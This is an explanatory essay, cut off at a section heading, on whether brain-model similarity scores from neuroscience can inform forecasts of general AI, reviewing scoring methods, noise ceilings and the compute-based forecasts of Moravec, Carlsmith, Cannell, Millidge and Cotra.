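# Can brain-model similarity scores serve as evidence about the distance to general AI?

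## What is a brain-model similarity score, and what would make it evidence about general AI?

A brain-model similarity score measures how closely the internal activity of an artificial neural network matches recordings from a brain given the same images, sounds or text. Neuroscientists compute these scores to find out which networks model the brain well. The practice became popular in 2013 and 2014, when networks trained to name the objects in photographs predicted activity in the visual cortex better than any other model at the time (Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues, 2018, *Brain-Score*). It has since spread to hearing, touch and language.

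Some AI forecasters use the scores to estimate how far today's systems are from general AI, meaning an AI system that can do the full range of intellectual work that skilled people do. They argue that when a network matches a brain region, engineers have rebuilt that part of human intelligence, and that the regions still without a match show how much work remains. Judging this argument requires some knowledge of how researchers calculate the scores.

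### Brains, recordings and networks

The cerebral cortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain. In *Parcellating Cerebral Cortex*, Van Essen and Glasser (2018) define a cortical area as a patch of that sheet that differs from its neighbours in function, internal structure, connections or map-like layout. Estimates of the number of human cortical areas range from about 50 to about 200 per hemisphere. In *A Multi-modal Parcellation of Human Cerebral Cortex*, Glasser, Coalson and colleagues averaged brain scans from 210 young adults, drew borders mostly where at least two of these properties changed sharply together, and identified 180 areas per hemisphere. They consider 180 a likely lower bound because some of their patches probably contain several areas. Research on similarity scores has relied heavily on a few visual areas: V1, V2, V4 and the inferior temporal cortex (IT). These make up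 most of the ventral stream, the pathway primates use to recognise objects.

Electrodes give the most direct recordings. Surgeons implant arrays of them in the cortex, and each electrode picks up the electrical pulses, or spikes, of one neuron or a small cluster. Experimenters count the spikes that follow each image. Because the method needs surgery, most of the data come from monkeys, usually two per study. One large current dataset, from *An extensive dataset of spiking activity* by Papale, Wang and colleagues, holds responses from macaque visual cortex to more than 25,000 natural images.

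Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) needs no surgery and covers the whole human brain, but it measures blood oxygen and not neurons, so a model that predicts fMRI data well has, strictly, predicted blood oxygen. The scanner divides the brain into voxels, small cubes about two millimetres on a side, and tracks a signal in each one that lags neural activity by a few seconds. That signal is less closely linked to neural activity than many users of the data assume. Epp, Castrillón and colleagues found in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex* (2025) that in about 40% of the voxels whose signal changed significantly during a task, oxygen use changed in the opposite direction from what the standard interpretation predicts.

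The other side of the comparison is an artificial network, which consists of simple units in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, applies a simple function to it and passes on the result, called the unit's activation. Training adjusts the weights until the network does its task well. When a researcher feeds in an image, the activations of one layer form a long list of numbers, which serves as the "recording" from the network. It is far better than any brain recording because it includes every unit in the layer and, for most image networks, is identical each time the same image is fed in.

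### A scoring run, step by step

The experiment that Schrimpf and colleagues describe is a good example because many later ones resemble it. Two macaques looked at 2,560 grey images, each showing an object from one of eight categories (faces, cars, fruits and so on) at a random position, size and angle against a natural background. Each image was shown about 50 times, for a tenth of a second each time, so that the researchers could average out some of the noise. They measured the average firing rates of 88 neurons in V4 and 168 in IT between 70 and 170 milliseconds after the image appeared.

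They then fed the same images to a network and recorded its activations at several layers. A layer can have a very large number of units, so they compressed each one to 1,000 numbers per image, keeping the combinations of units that varied most. For each neuron in turn they fitted a linear regression:

y = Xw + ε

Here y is the neuron's response to each image, X holds the network's 1,000 numbers for each image, w is the weights the regression chooses, and ε is noise. The researchers fitted the weights on some of the images and used them to predict the neuron's responses to the rest. The neuron's score is the correlation between its predicted and measured responses, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for none. The researchers took the median score over all neurons in the region and averaged it over several ways of splitting the images. They repeated this procedure for every layer and reported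 the best layer for each region.

This is linear predictivity. DenseNet-169, a network that labels photographs, had the highest score for IT, at 0.606. Squaring this correlation gives the share of variation accounted for, so the network captured about 37% of the image-to-image variation in a typical IT neuron's response. Part of the remainder is recording noise that no model could predict, so researchers usually compare a score with a noise ceiling, the highest score any model could reach on those data. Kazemian and Jedoui Al-Karkari (2026) teach nearly the same method in *BBScore*, a Stanford lecture on a newer scoring toolkit. By default they use ridge regression, a variant that penalises large weights, and then divide the score by the noise ceiling.

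The regression is linear so that it can select and mix the network's features but cannot build complicated new ones from them. If it predicts a neuron well, the relevant information was already present in that layer in an easily readable form. The method is still lenient. It fits a new set of weights for every neuron, so no single unit in the network has to behave like any single neuron. It also predicts only from model to brain, so features with no counterpart in the brain don't lower the network's score.

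### Comparing patterns of likeness

Representational similarity analysis compares a network with a brain without fitting weights to each neuron. For every pair of stimuli, the researcher measures how differently the network responds to the two and records the results in a table. A second table does the same for the brain. The score is the correlation between the two tables. It goes up if, for example, the network and the neurons in IT both respond similarly to a cat and a dog but very differently to a lorry.

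*Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* applied both methods to the same monkey recordings. The likeness comparison used 49 objects, so each table held 1,176 distinct pairs. The regression predicted IT both from networks and, as a yardstick, from real V4 recordings. The best networks predicted IT about as well as V4 did.

Because the tables contain only relations between stimuli, they make it easier to compare models with brains across species and recording methods. *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* (Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte, 2014) compared 37 models with fMRI data from human inferior temporal (IT) cortex and electrode recordings from monkey IT, using the same images throughout.

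The two methods can disagree about the same network. Multiplying one of the network's features by ten doesn't change how well an ordinary linear regression predicts, because the regression shrinks that feature's weight to a tenth. But the table of dissimilarities will then mostly reflect that feature, and the similarity score may fall sharply. A claim that a network matches IT is therefore incomplete unless it names the method used.

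### What Brain-Score is for

The best-known source of such scores is Brain-Score, an open platform that began as Martin Schrimpf's doctoral project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Researchers upload a model and receive its scores on a shared set of brain and behaviour datasets. According to MIT Quest, the institute's intelligence research initiative, the platform now covers language as well as vision and uses dozens of datasets.

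The first version of the overall Brain-Score was a plain average of three scores: linear predictivity for V4, linear predictivity for IT, and a behavioural score for how well the network reproduced people's pattern of errors from image to image. DenseNet-169 came top with 0.549, the average of 0.663, 0.606 and 0.378. The behavioural score complicates using the total to gauge AI progress, because people make mistakes on these images, so a network that named every object correctly would fall short of a perfect score. The most accurate network in the study did clearly better than people on about 4% of the images, and this lowered its behavioural score.

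The platform's founders, Schrimpf and colleagues, called it "a benchmark for the brain sciences" and declined to claim that it would automatically yield better models for machine learning. They hoped it would help people keep track of "how close we are" to an accurate model of the brain. Two years later, in *Integrative Benchmarking to Advance Neurally Mechanistic Models of Human Intelligence*, Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues (2020) were more hopeful about the benefits for AI. They expected models closer to the brain to generalise more as humans do, to be harder to fool with doctored inputs, and perhaps to use less energy. Neither paper offers the score as a measure of progress towards general intelligence, so forecasters who use it that way have to supply the argument themselves.

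### From a score to a forecast

"Distance" to general AI can mean the years until someone builds such a system, the inventions still missing, or the capabilities that current systems lack. These don't convert into one another at a fixed rate. One missing invention might take two years or thirty, and a long list of missing capabilities might require only more computing power and data. A correlation of 0.6 in IT doesn't measure any of these, so turning it into a forecast requires accepting five claims.

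1. *The score is real and not an artefact.* Correlations can come out high for reasons that have little to do with the brain, such as test images that closely resemble the ones used for fitting. Choosing the best layer after seeing the results also flatters a network, though with thousands of images the effect is probably small.

2. *A high score means the same computation.* Schrimpf and colleagues hold a version of this: the networks most similar to the brain in function will contain the mechanisms most like the brain's. But that is a claim about ranking. A forecaster needs something stronger, namely that above some score the network and the region compute the same thing.

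3. *The same computation means that the region's job is done.* The monkeys in the 2018 data looked passively at brief pictures, and the score used one average firing rate per image. A network could match all of that and still lack whatever IT contributes when an animal searches for something, remembers it or learns a new category.

4. *The regions done are a meaningful share of intelligence.* V4 and IT are two visual regions in a cortex with 180 or more areas on each side. There is also a problem of selection. In their 2020 paper Schrimpf and colleagues list the conditions that make a domain of intelligence ready for this kind of benchmark, and one of them is that models already exist which can perform at least some of the behaviour. A domain in which AI had got nowhere would not drag the average down with a low score, because it would have no score.

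5. *What remains will take work in proportion.* Suppose AI really had matched half of the cortex. The other half might go quickly, if the same training methods work everywhere, or very slowly, if engineers happened to start with the easy half.

The claims build on one another, so doubts accumulate. If each claim had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all of them were true would be about 33%.

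A leaky chain does not make the scores worthless, because a finding can be evidence for a conclusion without coming anywhere near proving it. The standard test is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a finding is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is:

likelihood ratio = P(finding | hypothesis) / P(finding | rival)

The vertical bar means "given". Let the hypothesis be that general AI is less than ten years away, and the rival that it is further off. Multiplying a person's initial odds on the hypothesis by the ratio gives the odds they should hold after seeing the score. A ratio of 5 turns even odds into five to one. For similarity scores, the difficulty is mostly in the denominator, the chance of seeing the same score if general AI is further off. If networks would match IT just as closely were general AI fifty years away, the ratio is 1, and the match should not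 change the forecast.

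## How have forecasters argued from brain matches to general AI?

Forecasters were using single parts of the brain to estimate the computing needed to match the whole decades before anyone computed a similarity score. They picked a part of the nervous system whose job a machine could already do, worked out how much computing the machine needed for it, and scaled that amount up to the size of the whole brain. They then used the falling price of computing to estimate when that much would be affordable.

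### Moravec and the retina

The roboticist Hans Moravec started from the retina, the sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye. According to Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, the retina processes about ten images a second and checks each one for edges and movement at a million points. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each such check, so matching the retina takes:

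1,000,000 points × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 1 billion instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Multiplying the retina's computing speed by 100,000 gives 100 trillion instructions per second for the brain, or 1e14 (the number after the "e" is the number of zeros).

Moravec treated robot programs and the retina as equivalent because they did the same job, finding edges and movement. He did not compare the programs' internal activity with recordings from retinal cells.

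The estimate also depended on the multiplier Moravec chose to scale the retina up to the whole brain. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that in the mid-1980s he scaled by number of neurons and got 1e13. In the 1990s he kept the same retina estimate but scaled by volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 1e14. His predicted dates hardly changed, from a $10,000 computer by 2020 or 2030 to a $1,000 one by about 2030, because computing had become cheaper faster than he had expected. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) likewise expected the hardware to be available in cheap machines in the 2020s. He thought the software would keep pace, because AI programs had tended to improve as fast as researchers got better computers.

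### Carlsmith's functional method

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, published a far more thorough attempt. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020) compared four ways of estimating how many operations per second would be enough to do everything the brain does. One of them, the "functional method", generalises Moravec's argument. It starts with the computation needed to approximate the function of one part of the brain, then scales that up to the whole brain.

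Carlsmith began by redoing Moravec's estimate for the retina. Besides detecting edges and movement, the retina anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when an expected flash doesn't come, and adapts to changes in light. Researchers have since trained networks to predict the firing of the retina's output cells. One by Maheswaranathan and colleagues reached a correlation above 0.7 on salamander cells whose own reliability was 0.8, and one by Batty and colleagues captured about 80% of the explainable variance (the part that isn't noise) in primate cells. Carlsmith's rough estimates for running such networks over a whole retina are 1e13 and 1e14 operations per second, which is 10,000 to 100,000 times Moravec's figure.

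Scaling from the retina to the whole brain adds more uncertainty. The brain is somewhere between a thousand and a million times bigger, depending on whether size is measured by neurons, mass, volume, energy use or synapses (the connections between neurons). Together, the retina estimates put the whole brain at anywhere from 1e12 to 1e20 operations per second. The closer match produced the higher estimates, which is a problem for the method. Predicting a cell's spikes is harder than finding edges, and it isn't clear how much of that extra detail a machine would need for vision.

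For the visual cortex, the arithmetic appears in a summary that accompanied the report, Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*. It starts from EfficientNet-B2, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories using about 1e9 operations per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, so keeping up with them takes 1e10 operations per second. Two corrections follow. The network falls short of human vision, so it would need more computing to catch up, and only part of the visual cortex is busy classifying images. This gives:

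whole brain = 1e10 × extra computing needed ÷ share of the brain doing this job

| Estimate | Share of the brain doing the job | Extra computing needed | Whole brain, operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1% to 1% | 10 times | 1e13 to 1e14 |
| Middle | 0.01% to 0.1% | 100 times | 1e15 to 1e16 |
| High | 0.003% to 0.03% | 1,000 times | 3e16 to 3e17 |

Carlsmith calls his values for the two corrections "very made-up", and they account for most of the spread. He mentions that networks of this kind are among the best predictors of activity in the visual cortex, as a reason to think they do some of what it does. But his formula doesn't use similarity scores, so EfficientNet-B2 would contribute the same 1e10 whether it scored 0.3 or 0.9.

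Another estimate shows how easily such numbers can agree by accident. *Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms* uses an image model that needs 2.6e12 operations per image, 2,600 times as many as EfficientNet-B2. It assumes the model does the work of all 280 million neurons in the visual area V1, scales up to the brain's 86 billion, and gets 8e15. That falls inside Carlsmith's middle row only because the network needs much more compute but is matched to a much larger share of the brain, and the two differences roughly cancel out.

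Carlsmith gave the functional method less weight than estimates built up from neurons and synapses. Overall, he thought it more likely than not that 1e15 operations per second is enough to match the brain, given the right software. He gave no date for general AI and warned that having enough computing power to run such a system doesn't mean anyone can build it.

### Cannell's forecast from training compute

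In 2022 the AI writer Jacob Cannell published a forecast that does give a date. He compared the computing that goes into *training* a network with the computing that a brain does while it grows up. His formula is:

P = C × T

C is the number of operations per cycle, T is the number of training cycles, and P is the total, usually called training compute. Cannell's claim is that the intelligence of the best systems, natural or artificial, is simply proportional to P, provided that they have flexible and efficient designs. To test it he imagined a committee of experts ranking 17 systems by intelligence, eight of them brains or parts of brains, and compared the ranking with his estimates of P. These are some of his figures:

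| System | Training compute P, in operations |
|---|---|
| Honey bee brain | 1e17 |
| AlexNet (2012 image classifier) | 5e17 |
| Owl monkey visual cortex | 1e21 |
| CLIP (OpenAI's image model, largest version) | 1e21 |
| Cat brain | 2e21 |
| Raven brain | 2e22 |
| VPT (OpenAI's Minecraft player) | 5e22 |
| GPT-3 (2020 language model) | 3e23 |
| Chinchilla (2022 language model) | 6e23 |
| Human linguistic cortex | 1e24 |
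| Human brain | 1e25 |

His full table also has a row for the computers that ran the Ethereum cryptocurrency until 2022. They performed 5e28 operations, thousands of times more than a human brain, but computation can produce intelligence only if a system uses it to learn, and these computers did not.

The figure for the human brain depends heavily on how one counts operations. Cannell starts from about 2e14 synapses. Neurons fire about once a second on average, so counting only the spikes that arrive (a "sparse" count) gives roughly 1e14 operations a second. But a synapse can handle up to about 100 spikes a second, and a conventional artificial network multiplies for every connection at every step, even when the input is zero. Counting the brain's operations this way (a "dense" count) gives about 1e16 a second. Cannell multiplies the dense count by 1e9 seconds, about 30 years, to get 1e25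 operations. He assigns the linguistic cortex a tenth of that because he takes it to be about a tenth of the brain.

The two counts differ by a factor of 100. On the dense count, GPT-3 used 3% of a human brain's training compute. On the sparse count, the brain's total is only 1e23, so GPT-3 had already used three times as much in 2020. Cannell chose the dense count because today's chips mostly can't take advantage of sparse activity. He also applied the same 100 per second to the other animals, so the choice affects where the machines rank among the brains but not how the brains rank against each other.

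Cannell made his forecast by extending the historical growth of training compute until it crossed these lines. His projection has AI reaching the level of a honey bee between 2012 and 2016, a raven between 2016 and 2024, and a human between 2026 and 2032. He calculated that 1e25 operations would take a single Nvidia Hopper chip, then about to go on sale, less than 1,000 years and would cost a few tens of millions of dollars. He put the chance of general AI by 2032 at about 75%, which he describes as a rough guess at what a more detailed model would give, adjusted for ways the trend might fail.

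### The forecast without the similarity scores

Cannell uses evidence from brain recordings when he compares GPT-3 and Chinchilla to the linguistic cortex. He cites studies finding that networks trained to predict words best explain the responses of the language areas, and that the layers of a network line up with stages of processing in the brain. He adds that for some tasks the stronger language models already predict 100% of the explainable variance. That figure comes from a 2021 study led by Martin Schrimpf, and it is a percentage of an estimated noise ceiling, not of everything the language areas do. In replies to readers, Cannell concluded that the networks are clearly computing the same things in the same ways as the matching brain regions. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has disputed this.

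The forecast dates would be the same without any of this evidence. They depend on GPT-3's training compute of 3e23 operations, the linguistic cortex's share of the brain (a tenth), the figure of 1e25 operations for the whole brain, and when the compute trend reaches that figure. Cannell added his summary of the brain evidence after publication, when a reader asked him to back up his claim that AI had reached the level of primate vision.

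The scores could still matter for Cannell's confidence in his forecast, which depends on the assumption that an operation in an artificial network produces as much intelligence as an operation in a brain. If brains learned a thousand times more from each operation, the target would be 1e28 instead of 1e25. A network that really did the linguistic cortex's job after a similar amount of training would be good evidence that the one-to-one ratio is about right.

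But a similarity score doesn't measure how many operations a network used. To get an exchange rate from it, forecasters have to assume that a high score means the network can do the brain's task, then look up how many operations its training took. It is more direct to test what the network can do. GPT-3 wrote fluent English after 3e23 training operations, and that would be just as informative if its activations looked nothing like a brain's.

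Cannell also wanted to rule out the idea that human intelligence depends on some special piece of brain design that engineers haven't found. The scores help a little with this, but he also argued that neuroscientists have found no major new structure unique to humans, that evolution had little time to produce one, and that the main parts of the human brain exist in other mammals. Given these other arguments, removing the scores might reasonably lower his 75% by only a few points, whereas he could not have made the forecast without the compute trend.

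### What Cannell's readers objected to

Many of the replies disputed the rankings. Cannell first wrote that VPT played Minecraft as well as trained or expert humans. An organiser of a Minecraft AI competition said this was wildly false. After reading the competition's rules, Cannell largely agreed and narrowed the claim to VPT's ability to craft diamond tools. They still disagreed about whether VPT was as capable as a cat. The organiser thought it was much less capable and suspected that it had memorised the most common human strategies. Cannell answered that a cat wired into Minecraft probably couldn't learn to make diamond tools either.

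Another reader brought up PaLM, a Google language model that still seemed far below human level even though it took 2.6e24 operations to train, more than twice Cannell's figure for the linguistic cortex. The same reader thought that Gato, a DeepMind system trained on many different tasks, was less capable than a typical lizard. Cannell put Gato closer to a raven. In his table, a raven's brain has 2,000 times the training compute of a lizard's, so the two placed Gato very far apart on his scale.

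I think that exchange does more damage than any single correction would. — 

Cannell's evidence for the formula is the ranking, but no committee met to produce it, and he judged the systems' intelligence himself. He says he chose the systems well before doing any calculations, which guards against picking convenient ones. In the replies, he weakened his claim slightly, saying the model predicts only a correlation and that many networks with far more training compute than a human brain would still fall short of general AI.

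Other readers raised different problems. One proposed testing whether a network could be trained to match a cat's visual cortex, allowing for the flexibility of a real animal, and was 80% confident that AI would not do better. Cannell replied that networks already recognised images as well as the human visual cortex, so the two disagreed about what counts as a match. Another reader expected a shortage of data and the profits from small, specialised models to slow the trend. A third doubted that Cannell's model fitted the history of AI any better than its main rival, the "biological anchors" forecast.

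### Comparing sizes, region by region

The AI researcher Beren Millidge made a similar comparison at about the same time, using size instead of training compute. He counted 16 billion neurons in the human cortex and about 1,000 synapses per neuron, and treated each synapse as one parameter, meaning one adjustable number in an artificial network. He then divided the total among the brain's functions and looked for a network to set beside each:

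| Function | Share of cortex | Parameters in the brain, by Millidge's count | Network for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | about 6% | 400 to 700 billion | PaLM, 540 billion |
| Hearing | about 7% | 700 billion to 1 trillion | Whisper (speech recognition), 1.2 billion |
| Vision | about 30% | 3 to 5 trillion | DALL-E 2 (image generation), 12 billion |

The language row looks like a close match, which Millidge took as a sign that language models were already at about human level, give or take a factor of ten. (Six per cent of 16 billion neurons would actually give 960 billion parameters, but the method isn't precise enough for that to matter.) The other two rows don't fit. Whisper was close to human accuracy at transcribing speech with roughly 600 to 800 times fewer parameters than the auditory cortex. For vision, the count implied that networks had to grow at least a thousandfold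 to compete with people, when they already seemed much closer.

Millidge noticed this and suggested that the artificial networks might be more efficient, or that the brain regions might do much more than the networks he compared them with. Either explanation would also undermine the language match. If an auditory network can do its job with under 1% of the brain's parameters, equal parameter counts in language don't show equal ability. Millidge, who used no similarity scores in his argument, estimated that the whole brain has 10 to 30 trillion parameters and concluded that general AI could be fairly near.

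The same kind of reasoning goes badly wrong in *The UnReasonable Effectiveness of small LLMs*, a blog post for people who run language models on their own computers. It divides the size of three networks by the number of neurons in a brain region with a similar job. A speech recogniser with 600 million parameters against 100 million neurons in the primary auditory cortex gives a ratio of 6. A speech generator gives 0.8, and an image model set against V1 gives 1.6. The prefrontal cortex, which the post treats as the brain's reasoning centre, has about 1.3 billion neurons, so:

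1.3 billion × 0.8 = 1.04 billion parameters

1.3 billion × 6 = 7.8 billion parameters

The post's summary gives the range as 1 to 13 billion parameters and says the industry's settling on models of 12 to 14 billion is a "stunning alignment". Those models are outside the narrower range that the post calculates, and most of the summary's range is also below 12 billion.

Even with the calculation corrected, the ratio of parameters to neurons varies widely with the inputs chosen. Using Whisper as the speech recogniser would double it to 12, and Millidge's figure of 1,000 parameters per neuron would give the prefrontal cortex 1.3 trillion parameters. The post warns that its analogy is speculative, but the analogy has no content until someone explains why the ratio should be the same for recognising speech as for planning.

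### Biological anchors and its record

The most influential forecast of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report, also from Open Philanthropy, which drew on Carlsmith's work. Cotra estimated how much computing it would take to train general AI from several biological reference points, such as the computing done by a human brain or by all of animal evolution. She then estimated how fast the available computing would grow. Her median date for general AI was in the early 2050s.

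The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026). He found that Cotra had been roughly right about spending on AI and the price of chips, but badly wrong about algorithms, which improved by about 200% a year instead of the 30% or so she expected. Her model and a 2023 update by Tom Davidson both projected that "effective compute", which is computing power multiplied by how efficiently programs use it, would grow 3.6-fold a year. It actually grew 10.7-fold a year, because computing power grew 3.6-fold and algorithms became 3.0 times as efficient.

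Cotra's main source was a single study, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, of how little computing power newer networks needed to match AlexNet at labelling images. This was an old and fairly easy task, and later research found much faster progress on harder tasks. Cotra had said that she spent less time on this number than on any other main part of the model. When John Crox put the measured growth rates into Davidson's version, the predicted date moved from 2043 to 2030.

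The model's estimates depend much more on the growth rate than on the brain anchors. Alexander describes the gap that the model had to cover as about twelve orders of magnitude. Growth of 3.6 times a year would close that gap in roughly 22 years, and growth of 10.7 times a year would close it in roughly 12. By contrast, he reports that the estimates barely change if one drops every anchor except a human brain planning hours to days ahead.

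Evidence from brain matches would have belonged in one place in Cotra's model, her estimate of how efficient machine learning was compared with the brain. She put it at about 300 times worse, give or take a factor of ten. *Open Thread 422*, a later post on Alexander's blog, reports that the reader David Schneider-Joseph noticed that her reference points for this estimate included dialysis machines compared with kidneys and solar panels compared with leaves. Those comparisons would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later. A good measurement of how networks compare with brain regions would have been a clear improvement, but it would not have been enough to fix the forecast, because at growth of 10.7 times a year, a factor of 300 takes only about two and a half years.

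Converted the same way, the seemingly large difference between Cannell's dense and sparse counts amounts to less than four years of growth in raw computing, at the actual rate of 3.6 times a year.

### How the forecasts look in December 2026

The hardware Moravec predicted arrived on time. Carlsmith noted in 2020 that a graphics chip costing about $10,000 could do up to 1e14 operations a second, which equals Moravec's estimate for the brain. That estimate may have been sound, but general AI did not arrive when the hardware became affordable.

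Cannell's forecast can't be scored until the end of 2032, but so far it looks much better than Cotra's original one. Many current forecasts fall inside his window or before it. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that could replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their methods extend recent trends in research automation and the pace of AI progress, and don't use brain regions.

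Forecasters are far from agreed on when general AI will arrive. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports that the LEAP panel of experts and experienced forecasters gave a median date of 2050 in a survey taken in April and May. The panel used a demanding standard, under which AI had to beat the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work for no more than five times the cost of a person. Its date may also be too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the 18 months that followed and found that AI experts had expected slower progress than occurred, and that forecasters with strong records in geopolitics had been even further off.

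If general AI arrives by 2032, Cannell will have been right about the date, but partly because of better algorithms, whose importance he played down. He thought that a lack of new algorithms rarely held progress back, and he based his forecast on raw computing. By the growth rates that Alexander reports, better algorithms have contributed almost as much as extra computing. Raw computing alone should have taken the largest training runs from GPT-3's 3e23 operations past Cannell's human-brain threshold of 1e25 by about 2023, and to more than 50 times that threshold by 2026. General AI did not appear when training runs crossed the threshold. Cannell's model allows for this because he gave each large training run only some chance of success, but this also makes the threshold hard to test.

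The critics of biological anchors were lucky in the same way. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, argued that Cotra's dates were too late, partly because researchers would probably discover a new approach to AI before the existing one produced results. Alexander judges that Yudkowsky was right about the dates, although the new approach hasn't come and the existing one produced results sooner. Cotra's anchors ended up close to where AI progress now seems to be heading, and Alexander says her method may have worked as intended, "or maybe it was just good luck".

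## What does it mean to explain all of the explainable variance?

Cannell's strongest brain evidence was a report that language models already predict 100% of the explainable variance on some tasks. Researchers can't directly observe how much of a recording is noise, so they estimate it by calculating a noise ceiling. The percentage they report depends heavily on how they calculate that ceiling.

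### How researchers set a ceiling

The most direct method is to show one subject the same stimuli many times. Suppose a monkey sees each of 1,000 images 20 times. A neuron's response to an image differs a little at each showing, and researchers treat those differences as noise. To measure it, they split the 20 showings into two halves, average the responses within each half, and correlate the two sets of averages across the images. Suppose the correlation, r, is 0.6. Averages over all 20 showings are less noisy than averages over ten, and the Spearman-Brown formula corrects for this:

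reliability = 2r / (1 + r) = 1.2 / 1.6 = 0.75

If the experimenters repeated the whole session, the new averages would correlate with the old ones at about 0.75. A perfect model's predictions would correlate more strongly with either set, because the predictions would contain no noise. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla et al., 2025) shows that the correlation between two equally noisy measurements is roughly the square of the correlation between either one and the true signal. The ceiling for a perfect model is therefore about 0.87, the square root of 0.75.

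Few language experiments repeat their stimuli often enough to estimate a ceiling from the repeats. A monkey may see an image dozens of times, but people in a language study usually read or hear each sentence once. Researchers can instead predict one participant's responses from the recordings of the others, using the same regression they use for a network. The resulting brain-to-brain score is typically lower than a ceiling from repeated trials, partly because people's brains respond differently to the same sentence and partly because the recordings used as predictors are noisy.

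Adding people to the group of predictors averages out some of that noise, so the score tends to rise with the size of the group. With five participants, researchers can predict one person's responses from those of one, two, three or four others, fit a curve to the results and extend it to an infinitely large group. The level the curve approaches estimates how well a perfect model of an average person would do. It leaves out whatever is peculiar to the individual. If one participant reliably responds more strongly than the others to sentences about dogs, this method counts that difference as unexplainable, even though it is real. The method also extrapolates a long way, from at most four people to infinitely many.

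### From a correlation to a percentage

Once they have a ceiling, researchers usually divide by it:

normalised score = r / c

Here r is the correlation between the model's predictions and the recording, and c is the ceiling. Suppose a model reaches a correlation of 0.30 on a dataset with a ceiling of 0.32. Three different percentages describe this result:

- 0.30 / 0.32 = 94% of the ceiling
- 0.30² / 0.32² = 0.09 / 0.1024 = 88% of the explainable variance
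- 0.30² = 9% of all the variance in the recording

The share of variance explained is a squared correlation, so the share of explainable variance explained is the square of the ratio between a model's correlation and the ceiling. Many reports give the unsquared ratio but call it explainable variance explained. The two figures are close when a model is near the ceiling but differ more further down. For example, a model whose correlation is half the ceiling has explained only a quarter of the explainable variance.

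A low ceiling also makes the percentage more sensitive to errors in estimating the ceiling. If the true ceiling in this example were 0.40, the normalised score would fall from 94% to 75% without any change in the model. Such errors tend to inflate models' normalised scores, because brain-to-brain scores from small samples are usually too low. Feather and colleagues describe these brain-to-brain scores as a lower bound on how well one brain really predicts another.

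### The study behind "nearly 100%"

*The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) compared 43 language models with recordings from the language network, the set of cortical areas that respond selectively to language. Three of the models were word embeddings, which give each word the same list of numbers in every context. Two were recurrent networks, which process one word at a time and carry forward a summary of the earlier words. The other 38 were transformers, the design behind today's chatbots, which process each word by weighting the other words in the text by their relevance.

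The recordings came from three earlier experiments. Two used fMRI and one used electrocorticography (ECoG), in which surgeons place electrodes directly on the surface of a patient's brain. In each experiment the researchers located the language network by comparing responses to real sentences with responses to strings of made-up words. They then calculated each model's linear predictivity, holding out a fifth of the stimuli at a time, and divided it by a ceiling extrapolated to infinitely many people. GPT2-xl, a 2019 transformer from OpenAI with 1.5 billion parameters, did best overall:

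| Dataset | Task | People | Ceiling | Ceiling squared | GPT2-xl, share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira2018 (fMRI) | Read 627 sentences in short passages | 10 | 0.32 | 10% | close to 100% |
| Fedorenko2016 (ECoG) | Read 52 sentences, word by word | 5 | 0.17 | 3% | close to 100% |
| Blank2014 (fMRI) | Listened to eight stories of about five minutes | 5 | 0.20 | 4% | 32% |

The squared ceilings show how little of the variance in each recording was explainable. On the ECoG data, a model could score 100% by predicting about 3% of the variance. For comparison, Schrimpf and colleagues give a ceiling of 0.82 for monkey IT, which corresponds to 67%. On the stories, GPT2-xl scored 32% of a ceiling of 0.20, which is a correlation of 0.064, so it predicted about 10% of the explainable variance and 0.4% of the total.

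Earlier models had typically explained 30% to 50% of the predictable signal, so the result attracted a lot of attention. Models that did well on one dataset tended to do well on the others, with correlations of 0.50 and 0.63 between the passages and the other two datasets. To find what the best models had in common, the researchers measured how well each model predicted the next word in Wikipedia articles, which correlated with its brain score at 0.44. Scores on GLUE, a collection of other language tasks such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether one sentence follows from another, did not correlate with brain scores. Models that were better at next-word prediction also tended to be better at predicting how long people take to read each word, with a correlation of 0.67. Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that the brain's language system, like the models, is optimised to predict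 what comes next.

They also tested untrained copies of the models, with random weights. Untrained GPT2-xl averaged about 51% of the ceiling across the three datasets. Random word embeddings with the same number of features per word stayed below 15%, so the number of features alone doesn't explain the result. The researchers suggested that the transformer's design makes its processing somewhat like the brain's even before training.

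GPT2-xl's performance should have made forecasters cautious from the start. The paper describes language models as far from human level on the hardest parts of language understanding. If a score near 100% had meant that AI had matched the language network's work, language models would have had little room to improve at language after 2019, but GPT-3 and its successors improved greatly.

Schrimpf and colleagues later found that they had mistakenly given the models the passages on each topic in a fixed order, whereas the original experiment had shuffled the order for each participant. They rescored the models with the correct context and reported that the results hardly changed. The more serious problem was how they chose the test sentences.

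### How the answers leaked into the test

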